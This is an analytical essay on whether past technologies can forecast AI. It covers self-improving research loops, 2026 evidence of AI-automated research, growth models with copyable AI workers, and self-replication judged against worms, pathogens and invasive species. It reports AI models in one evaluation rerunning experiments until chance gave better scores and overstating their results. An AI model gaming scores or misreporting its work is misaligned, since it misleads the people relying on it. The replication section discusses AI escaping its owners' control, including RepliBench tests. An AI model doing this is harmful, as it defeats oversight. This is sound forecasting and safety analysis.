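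Much of this range comes from judgement. The best single measurement is 1.4, and each adjustment is large enough to move it across the threshold or well away from it. Headcount is also a poor measure of research effort if the average researcher became better or worse as the field grew. Davidson and colleagues cite another estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the software loop would accelerate at about 50%, assuming nobody deliberately slows it down. For the loops that involve hardware, their figures are 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. They expect the effects to add up, and give all three loops together about a 90% chance of accelerating. But a chip factory takes years to build, so an acceleration that starts with chip production would give people longer to notice it.

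Even if r is high today, there must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches it. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to be just above the first AI systems able to replace human researchers, since those systems will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up.

### Waiting for experiments

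The main objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers with no spare computing power would have plenty of ideas but no way to test them. Past software progress may have come mostly from growth in computing power, in which case it would end once the supply of chips stopped growing.

The growth equation can include this if research input R depends on both research labour L and computing power for experiments K, so that R = L^a · K^(1−a), where a is the weight of labour. If L grows in proportion to A but K is fixed, R grows only as A^a, and progress accelerates only if a × r exceeds 1. Davidson and colleagues assume a labour share of 60% for research on chips. With that share and the best measured value of r, 1.4, a × r is 0.84 and progress slows down.

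Forethought first replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When researchers can train a given model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind. K in the equation then grows with A, and the condition goes back to r > 1. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with more time to think could also choose their experiments better, catch bugs before running them, stop failed runs early, or work on techniques that need little computing power.

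The strength of the first reply depends on which experiments matter. An experiment on a model of fixed size needs less computing power as software improves. But if the important discoveries appear only in the largest models anyone can train, each useful experiment will still take up a large share of the available chips, however efficient the software becomes. Forethought accepts that its workarounds would have drawbacks. It also raises the more worrying possibility that growing computing power let researchers pick the easy ideas at each new scale. With the scale fixed, the easy ideas might run out much sooner than the historical data suggest.

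A company may need months to train a leading model, which would limit how often a new generation could take over the research. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective computation into the model. This seems a reasonable answer to the claim that training times would rule out acceleration, but they could still delay it substantially.

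### How often feedback loops take over

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, takes a more sceptical approach. It first estimates how often any technology makes a sudden jump, then examines each reason for expecting AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) to be an exception.

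The size of a jump is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that one advance was worth. In a record of chess programs' ratings, for instance, an advance in 2007 was worth a little over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare. AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely ones, though it had not finished looking.

For the second step, AI Impacts often checks whether ordinary technologies share the feature that supposedly makes AGI special. For example, some people expect a jump because intelligence may depend on one simple idea that somebody could discover all at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. This is a test of relevance in Salmon's sense, since a feature is a poor reason to put a new case outside a class if many past cases in that class had the feature but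 not the outcome.

AI Impacts answered the argument from self-improvement in the same way. Positive feedback loops are common, but they very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. So anyone who points out that AI could improve AI also has to explain why this loop would be exceptional. AI Impacts was not convinced that anyone had, but it regarded the question as open.

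This is a correct reply to Good, and the growth model supports it, since every loop with an r below 1 slows down by itself. It is harder to use as a base rate for AI. AI Impacts did not count feedback loops or say how often they took over, and most of the familiar ones do not produce researchers. Population growth did produce them, and it dominated the world for centuries. Another problem is that AI Impacts' base rate is for sudden jumps. AI Impacts says a feedback loop would not strictly cause a jump, because each step would be only slightly faster than the last, although the result might look much like a jump from outside.

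The AI Impacts page dates from about 2018, soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go. AI Impacts thought the self-improvement argument would be strong if there were either a good reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or a quantitative model, based on measured relationships, that implied very fast growth. Forethought tried to build such a model in 2025. Its estimated range includes 1, so the sceptical answer is still possible, but this is much more evidence than AI Impacts had. AI systems have since begun to do a large part of AI research, so there is now some direct evidence too.

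### Automated research in late 2026

The fullest public account by a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

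Code is only one input to research. In a July note, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used standard economic models to estimate the effect of writing eight times as much code. In every model he tried, a researcher's effective output more than doubled, provided the code was as good as before and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

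Claude did best where somebody else had set the goal. Anthropic tests each Claude model on making a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In another project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

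The models' judgement about what to try next was weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

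AI did worse in an outside test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI evaluation that covers a research project from beginning to end. Epoch gave two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of training AI models after their initial training. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them better scores, and their write-ups overstated how original and useful their methods were.

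Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks, and that AI is far from automating AI research, although recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

None of these tests measures whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. METR tried to measure this at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

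Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives the underlying figures. Scores for Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because other companies' models are better tuned to the benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other causes had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

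This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

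People still direct AI development, even where AI systems do some of the work. On 30 November the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its *Technical primer* on the use of AI to build AI. It describes AI systems that write code, carry out experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic likewise wrote in June that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

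### Faster research and a faster loop

A doubled pace could come from a loop that will keep speeding itself up, or from a large but limited gain. Suppose AI made 80% of research work instantaneous, while people did the remaining 20% as slowly as ever. Research would go five times as fast, and further improvements in the AI's share of the work would add nothing. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already ran into it when its engineers began producing far more code and the time people needed to review it became a new bottleneck.

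A limited gain also speeds up progress only temporarily. If AI doubled research input once and then raised it no further, the growth rate in the equation would double at first (with λ = 1). But research would reach the harder problems sooner, and growth would gradually return to its old rate. The lasting benefit would be r extra doublings. With r = 1.2 and software that doubles in efficiency every six months, which was Forethought's estimate for 2025, progress would end up permanently about seven months ahead of the old trend. To sustain a doubled pace for years, AI would have to keep increasing its contribution.

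AI's contribution is growing, since each new model takes over more of the work, but that does not settle whether r is above 1. While AI is replacing people, research speeds up because more of it is automated, and this would happen at r = 0.7 as well as at r = 1.2. The two cases are easy to tell apart only when little is left to automate. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat the initial speed-up from automation separately from the acceleration after it, and METR's figure concerns the initial speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so there is reason to expect the pace to keep rising for now. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

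The partial loop has already made simple trend lines unreliable for anyone forecasting from past technologies. Extending Anthropic's earlier trend from October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the following year's progress on METR's main measure. But the reasons for expecting a far larger break from trend depend on r, and all the estimates of r come from past technologies, including chess programs, image recognition and chips. Discarding the whole reference class would therefore mean losing the best evidence that the loop could accelerate, as well as the evidence that it might not.

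The loop also affects some outcomes much more than others. Anthropic expects that even if AI research were fully automated, many things would still have to wait on the rest of the world, since no amount of intelligence can reveal early what a drug does to people over decades. The record of how quickly hospitals and factories adopted earlier inventions has therefore lost less of its value than the record of how quickly software improved. The same is true of the record of past disasters. Faster research might leave less time to prevent a disaster, but it takes a further argument to show that it changes the chance of one.

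The earlier formula for combining a base rate with a new mechanism assumed that the mechanism either operates or does not. AI research could also fall in between, with AI making the work several times faster until human review or the supply of chips prevents further acceleration. Past technologies would then still be a fair guide to the general course of progress, but a forecaster would have to predict earlier dates. The old trend would apply unchanged only if AI added almost nothing to research, which no longer seems likely, at least at Anthropic.

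## Copying as the missing mechanism

AI would differ from earlier technologies even if it never improved itself, because people can copy a trained AI system. A surgeon takes decades to build her skill and can't transfer all of it to someone else. After training an AI system once, a company can run copies of it on as many computers as it can pay for.

People often conflate two claims about copying. One is that people can duplicate a trained AI worker for little more than the cost of the computers it runs on, which would make labour copyable. The other is that an AI system might make working copies of itself without a person doing it, which is self-replication. The terminology adds to the confusion. Trammell and Korinek's survey of economic models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), uses "self-replicate" for machines producing more machines, which could happen entirely on their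 owners' orders.

Either claim could be true without the other. A company might run millions of copies of a system that never copies itself unasked, and a system might copy itself onto a few thousand computers without being good enough to replace many workers. Copyable labour is a reason to doubt that the economy will continue to grow at its historical pace, while self-replication is a reason to doubt that a technology will continue to stay where its owners put it.

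### Workers made in factories

A standard equation for the output of an economy, Y, is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

K is capital, such as machines, buildings and computers, L is labour, A is the economy's level of technology, and α is the weight of capital. With α = 0.4, doubling capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by about 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). A second doubling brings the total gain to 74%. After ten doublings, capital is 1,024 times as large, but output is only 16 times as large. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which helps until there is nobody left to use them.

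But investment can buy AI workers as well as machines. If the number of workers doubles along with the capital, output also doubles (2^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2), and ten such doublings multiply it by 1,024.

Copying workers also changes how long growth can last. Suppose a society invests the same share of its output every year. If the number of workers is fixed, capital grows faster than output, so each year's investment adds a smaller percentage to capital, and growth fades unless technology improves. If investment can also add workers, output keeps up with capital, and growth need not slow even without new inventions. If technology improved too, growth would speed up.

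*Brain emulation economies* (2015), an essay by Hanson, treats the shortage of workers as the latest limit on economic growth. Foragers could easily have more children but struggled to find new sources of food, and their economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Farmers could add people and tools, but good land was scarce, and their economy doubled about every thousand years. Industrial economies have enough land and can build machines quickly, but they cannot add skilled workers nearly as fast, and they have lately doubled about every 15 years. Hanson imagines computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to do those people's jobs. Factories could make the computers to run these workers as fast as they make other machines, so he thinks the economy might double in a month or less.

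Hanson's earlier *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* gives more cautious numbers for the idea. In its model, the price of computers halves every two years, and doubling all inputs less than doubles output. Before machines can replace workers, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If jobs that only humans can do keep a fifth of labour's old weight, doubling takes 27 months.

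Copying alone does not produce that result. Growth after the change is

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45%.

Here 1% is the yearly improvement in general technology, 0.27 is the combined weight of labour and computers, and 34.7% is the yearly rate at which computers get cheaper. The 0.23 is 1 minus the 0.27 and the 0.5 weight of other capital. If computers stopped getting cheaper, the same formula would give growth of only a little over 4%. Hanson's tenfold speed-up therefore needs both copyable workers and computer prices that keep falling for a long time.

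Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated that with technology held constant, a society that invests a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year if each copy of an AI worker as productive as the average American cost no more than about $15,000. They estimated this cost from the computing power of the human brain and also got $15,000, which is right at the threshold. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which they consider possible, growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

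Every copy needs a computer to run on. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. The supply is growing fast, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that the computing power used for each leading model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030. More efficient software also lets the same hardware run more copies, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these gains to population growth among AI workers. Copying and the self-improvement loop therefore reinforce each other, although neither requires the other.

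### The record before 1880

Whether the past lacks anything like copyable labour depends on how far back the record goes. While more food led to more people, who in turn produced more food, labour grew with the economy, as it would if factories could make AI workers. Davidson dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when birth rates in richer countries began to fall as incomes rose.

Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. But over the past 10,000 years, the growth rate of total world output has risen. It first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

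Davidson says his argument is partly a claim that this time is different. Research on AI would have to pay off far better than research has over the past century. But the result would be a return to the older pattern, in which labour grew along with output and growth accelerated, so he can still draw on a historical record after changing the reference class.

The ancient figures in that record are highly uncertain, and most papers on the subject attribute the rise in growth to a structural change around the Industrial Revolution, whereas Davidson stresses a loop that had been running for thousands of years. The comparison with AI is also loose, since people take about two decades to raise and train, while somebody with a spare computer can start another copy of an AI system almost at once. Davidson drew a modest conclusion in 2021, giving growth above 30% a year a more than 10% chance of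 happening this century. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than one in three that such growth would follow.

### Jobs the copies cannot do

The growth equation treats all labour as interchangeable, and most of the replies from economists start with that assumption. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have expected the old 2% growth rate to end, but it didn't.

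Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how much the tasks left to people would affect the gains from automation. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost, people move to the other 10%, and the tasks depend on each other about as much as capital and labour seem to. Output then rises a hundredfold. If people still have to do 25% of the tasks and the tasks depend on each other more strongly, output rises only eightfold. Both are one-off gains, so the growth rate depends on how long automation takes. A hundredfold gain would be about 26% a year over 20 years, or about 6% a year over 80 years.

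*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, fits a model to American data and projects slower growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth does not explode until around 2060, and then only because machines have taken over the last human tasks.

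Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has no stock of digital workers. Investment could build up such a stock, which might relieve the model's main drag on growth, slow-growing human labour. Coey also doubts that quantities estimated from the past 40 years will stay the same once AI changes how people do research. This is the Lucas critique again, and it is a fair point against using the model as a forecast. But Coey admits that suggesting changes to a model is far easier than building a better one, and he offers no alternative estimate.

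Even if AI could do every job, something else would become scarce. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all work and that computing power keeps increasing. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, with no explosion. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks and shows that people would remain necessary if machines could never do an essential one.

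Natural resources limit growth less than human labour does. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the weight of the inputs that investment cannot increase. At present that is mainly human labour, with a weight of about two thirds, so technology that improves by 1% a year gives growth of 1.5% a year. If labour became copyable and only natural resources stayed fixed, with a weight of 5%, the same improvement in technology would give growth of 20% a year.

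Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to estimate a base rate for bottlenecks. Growth rates have risen roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. A rule of thumb for cases with so little data gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth rates rise tenfold again. They settled on a lower figure after looking at land, energy and factories in detail. One case is weak evidence, but someone who accepts the new mechanism can still use their method to ask how often something has got in the way of faster growth.

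### The second audio player

AI Impacts replied to the argument from copying that almost every product takes much less effort to make again than to make the first time, and that all software is easy to copy. Yet new software rarely causes a sudden jump, because it replaces something slightly worse that was already on every machine. A better audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each already had an audio player. AI Impacts concluded that copying might amplify a jump that had some other cause but could hardly create one.

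This reply is convincing about sudden jumps. If the first AI system able to do most jobs follows one that could do nearly as many, its copies will mostly replace copies of the older system.

The claim about labour concerns how fast the total amount of work can grow once AI workers exist, however gradually they arrive. A second copy of an AI worker can do another job and can move to wherever workers are scarce, including the factories that make computers, whereas a second copy of an audio player on the same computer is useless. Older software could not add labour in this way because each program had a narrow use and left people with everything else. So copyability alone is nearly irrelevant to growth, in Salmon's sense, and becomes relevant only if the software can also do most kinds of work. No software had both properties during the decades of steady growth. Those decades are still evidence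 against the view that copying will transform the economy while people have to do many of the essential tasks.

Growth rises tenfold in Hanson's model of copied workers, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that most innovation consists of many small steps and that AI would probably be no exception. Yudkowsky notes that the model contains no mind smarter than a human, so it isn't a model of an intelligence explosion.

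### Things that already copy themselves

With copyable labour, people still decide how many copies to run. Self-replication could take that decision away from them. Most technologies, such as the steam engine, lack this mechanism, but computer worms, pathogens and introduced species all copy themselves without anyone deciding that they should, and there are records of all three.

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) describes one that spread across the internet in January 2003. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 in all. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited six months earlier, but most owners of those machines had not installed it.

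Pathogens spread by the same arithmetic as Fermi's neutrons. An outbreak dies out if the average number of people each infected person infects, called the reproduction number, stays below 1. Isolation and contact tracing pushed it below 1 for SARS in 2003, after about 8,000 known cases. Similar measures failed to stop the closely related virus that causes COVID-19, partly because people could pass it on before they felt ill. Knowing that something copies itself is therefore not enough to predict how far it will spread.

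Introduced species are a useful case because ecologists have tried to estimate how often they become pests. Williamson and Fitter (1996), in *The Varying Success of Invaders*, set out the "tens rule". About one in ten of the species that people bring into a region appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. That makes about one pest for every 1,000 species imported. Williamson and Fitter counted anything between 5% and 20% at each step as agreeing with the rule, so the overall rate could be as low as one in 8,000 or as high as one in 125. They also listed exceptions, including insects that people had released to control pests.

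Later counts found higher success rates than the rule predicts. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion Success of Vertebrates in Europe and North America*, looked at freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had carried between the two continents. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread. About one in four introduced species therefore spread, compared with the one in a hundred expected from a rate of one in ten at each step. In a 2018 review, *Tens Rule*, Jeschke and Pyšek proposed replacing the rule with a success rate of about 50% per step for vertebrates and 25% for other organisms. Even these figures may be too high, because species that died out soon after arriving often went unrecorded.

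### Choosing a class of replicators

Past technologies provide no base rate for cases that involve copying, but these records of other replicators might.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI system will start running outside its owners' control. If it then has a one in ten chance of establishing itself, and a one in ten chance of spreading once established, the chance that all three happen is 0.1%. With the vertebrate figures, it is 2.5%. The result depends heavily on which replicators the forecaster picks, but both sets of success rates come from things that copy themselves, unlike a rate taken from steam engines and aircraft.

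Introduced species may still be a poor reference class for AI systems. A rabbit released in a new country can eat unguarded grass, but a large AI model needs expensive chips whose owners pay for the electricity and may notice someone else using them. An owner can also switch off a computer far more easily than a government can remove rabbits. These differences suggest that AI systems would succeed less often than introduced species, though other differences suggest the opposite. Rabbits cannot plan, but a capable AI system might look for unwatched computers and change its approach after a failure. It could also copy itself far faster than an animal can breed.

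Computer worms are closer in speed and operate in the same environment, but they have mostly been small programs that followed fixed instructions and ran on ordinary computers. Pathogens evolve around people's defences, but without foresight. No class has all the relevant features, so a careful forecaster would give a wide range and say whether each mismatch raises or lowers the estimate. That is still more informative than rejecting the record of past technologies without replacing it. Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they first engineered living organisms.

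### Tests of replication

Direct tests can narrow the range further, and their results are among the evidence that would change sceptical forecasters' minds. *RepliBench* (2025), from the AI Security Institute, split replication into component abilities and tested five leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, and on the hardest versions of 9. The institute concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of replicating by itself, but that they were improving quickly. The models did worst at passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods.

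Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*, reported the more alarming result that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could make a working copy of themselves. But their test was closer to copying a program on a machine you already control than to spreading across computers that other people defend. The two results are compatible, since making a copy is only the first of several steps in spreading.

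By the end of 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from less than 5% in 2023. The institute had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would probably fail in real conditions. A high score shows what a model can do when asked. A forecast also needs the chance that a model would try, or that somebody would tell it to, and the chance that it would get past real defences.

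In the terms used for introduced species, most of this evidence concerns arrival. The models' weakness at keeping copies running concerns establishment. Under the tens rule, nine in ten species would fail at that stage, but in later counts of vertebrates only half did. Leading models have become much better at long, unsupervised tasks since these tests, so under the same conditions the models of late 2026 would probably score higher than those tested in 2025.

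## Reference-class tennis: rival classes, rival answers

Comparing AI with rabbits gives a forecaster a different answer from comparing it with steam engines, and anyone who dislikes that answer can propose another comparison. Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about this in 2005, on a mailing list for people interested in the far future. Yudkowsky had written that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, then counting how many came true and how long they took.

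Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that nobody can make up a class and call the result an outside view. He asked why the class shouldn't be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Someone with a conclusion already in mind will choose the class, decide which cases belong in it and remember the ones that fit. Kahneman's curriculum team was in a better position because its class was obvious and its expert knew what had happened to earlier teams. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's standard was much too strict, since people learn from looser comparisons all the time and a determined person can bias any method.

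Three years later Hanson published an outside view of his own, *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), about the "singularity", a sudden speed-up in growth that many people expect AI to cause. He complained that almost everyone who wrote about it imagined the details and forgot how quickly errors build up in that kind of reasoning. He looked instead at earlier jumps in the growth of brains and economies.

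The tennis metaphor came up in 2009 under *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a LessWrong post about climate science by a user called taw. Taw wrote that climate scientists are very probably right if classed with mainstream scientists in general, look much less reliable if classed as members of a highly politicised science, and are almost certainly wrong if classed with scientists who predict doom. Taw could not see what made any of these classes more valid than the others, and suspected that with enough thought anyone could find a class to support any conclusion. In the first comment, Yudkowsky remarked on how many disputes "end in a game of reference class tennis". He guessed that people start from an intuition and then point to whichever past cases they got it from.

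Taw still defended the method, replying that even a fairly bad reference class beats the best inside view anyone can realistically expect. In January 2010 taw put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, by taw's count, had come true. Taw and Hanson used the same method, but taw expected no singularity and Hanson expected an economy that doubled every week or two. Yudkowsky answered both in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*.

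### Prophecies, inventions and species

Taw's class contains predictions, while Hanson's contains events. Farming and industry brought new worlds, and according to Hanson they came with little warning. If nobody predicted them, they are missing from taw's record, which makes new worlds look rarer than they have been. The opposite belief, that the future will be much like the past, has also done badly over any period long enough to include one of these changes.

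The blogger Scott Alexander compared two reference classes for the risk from AI in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels could foresee their effects, so arguments that AI will destroy humanity should not impress people much. Alexander tried to turn this into a base rate. About a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. His rival class was the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species has developed from an earlier one in the human family, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*. By his account, the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which gives a rate of about 100%. Alexander meant the second class only as a counterexample, and his own estimate of the chance that AI will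 cause human extinction was 33%.

A rate of 0 in 100 does not mean that the chance is exactly zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to get a less extreme number. If an outcome happened in s of n cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that, before anyone looked, every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n cases without the outcome, the average of those rates, weighted by how well each one fits the record, is

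∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. A hundred harmless inventions therefore give 1 in 102, or about 1%. A dozen species that all displaced their predecessors give 13 in 14, or 93%.

The rule's forecast for inventions depends heavily on how many are counted. It would need about 830 harmless inventions to give 0.12%, the median sceptic's forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, but only three to give the concerned group's 20%. Someone might reasonably count only technologies that could have killed everyone, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which leaves two cases and a forecast of 25%. If AI is in a class by itself, there are no cases and the rule gives 50%, which is its starting assumption. The rule also assumes that, before any cases are examined, a 90% extinction rate for inventions is as plausible as a 1%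 rate. Hardly anyone believes this, so the rule's answers for very small classes deserve little weight.

Nobody survives to record an extinction either, so every civilisation that counts its past inventions will find that none was fatal. Taw's answer, given in the discussion of climate science, was that most kinds of disaster come in many sizes, so if nuclear war had a real chance of destroying humanity, smaller nuclear wars should be killing millions every few years. This is a fair point about wars and epidemics. It is weaker for a disaster that would either stay minor or become total, which is often the kind that people who worry about a self-improving AI have in mind.

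The species class has a similar flaw. Only one human species is alive today, so any list of its predecessors will show that all of them disappeared, whatever the cause. Some may have evolved into their successors rather than died out. A broader class would cover every species that has had to live alongside a more intelligent one. It would include the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, but also rats and pigeons, which have done well around people. Nobody has counted that class, but its extinction rate must be well below 100%.

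Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, compare it with electricity and the internet. Such technologies took decades to change most of the economy because firms had to reorganise their work before they gained much from them. This history is good evidence about how quickly offices and hospitals will adopt AI, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will stay under control, because no electric motor could escape human control. A critic made much the same point in replying that a slow transformation can still be different in kind.

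### Doubling in weeks

Hanson did more counting for his reference class than anyone else in this dispute. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) described two million years of estimated world output as a few long periods of steady growth, which he called modes. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years for hunters, every 909 years for farmers, and every 6.3 years for industry. He also included animal brains before humans, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

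Each mode was between about 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next change of mode is like one of the three earlier ones, dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives the new doubling time:

| Earlier change | How many times faster | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | about 150 | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | about 250 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | about 140 | 2.3 weeks |

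Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate. But he also fitted a second model, which added the modes together, and it matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7% for the first. The second model needed an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, followed by industry with a doubling time of 15 years. Because it split one large jump into two smaller ones, its forecasts for the next doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years. The longest forecast from the two models is about 160 times the shortest, and the choice between the models depends on whether the Industrial Revolution was one change or two.

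The 6.3-year figure is itself a projection. In the preferred model, the world is still partway through a slow change to full industrial growth, which would eventually reach almost 12% a year, far more than the world economy has ever sustained.

The predicted dates for the next growth mode did worse than the predicted doubling times. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper in 2000. In *Outside View of Singularity* he wrote that the world was perhaps overdue for another change, which would take a few years at most and lead to a doubling time of between a week and a month. He has since become less specific. In a later post, quoted in a reply called *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicted that the change would come within the next few centuries and take roughly a decade,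 after which the economy would double every few months or faster.

The underlying data are also poor. In the EA Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a statistical model of long-run growth admitted that, with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might reveal no more than an informal argument.

Hanson also used his reference class to forecast who would gain. In each earlier change, the first people to adopt the new way of living did better than everyone else, but by less each time. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of western Europe. Hanson attributed this trend to societies becoming better at sharing discoveries and more dependent on each other. He concluded that the next change would bring only moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement taking over the world.

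A commenter on that post replied that farmers and factory owners could not easily hide their methods, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. This applies the same missing-mechanism argument to the class of growth modes. A forecaster therefore still has to address the argument after replacing the class of past inventions with one that includes the largest changes in history.

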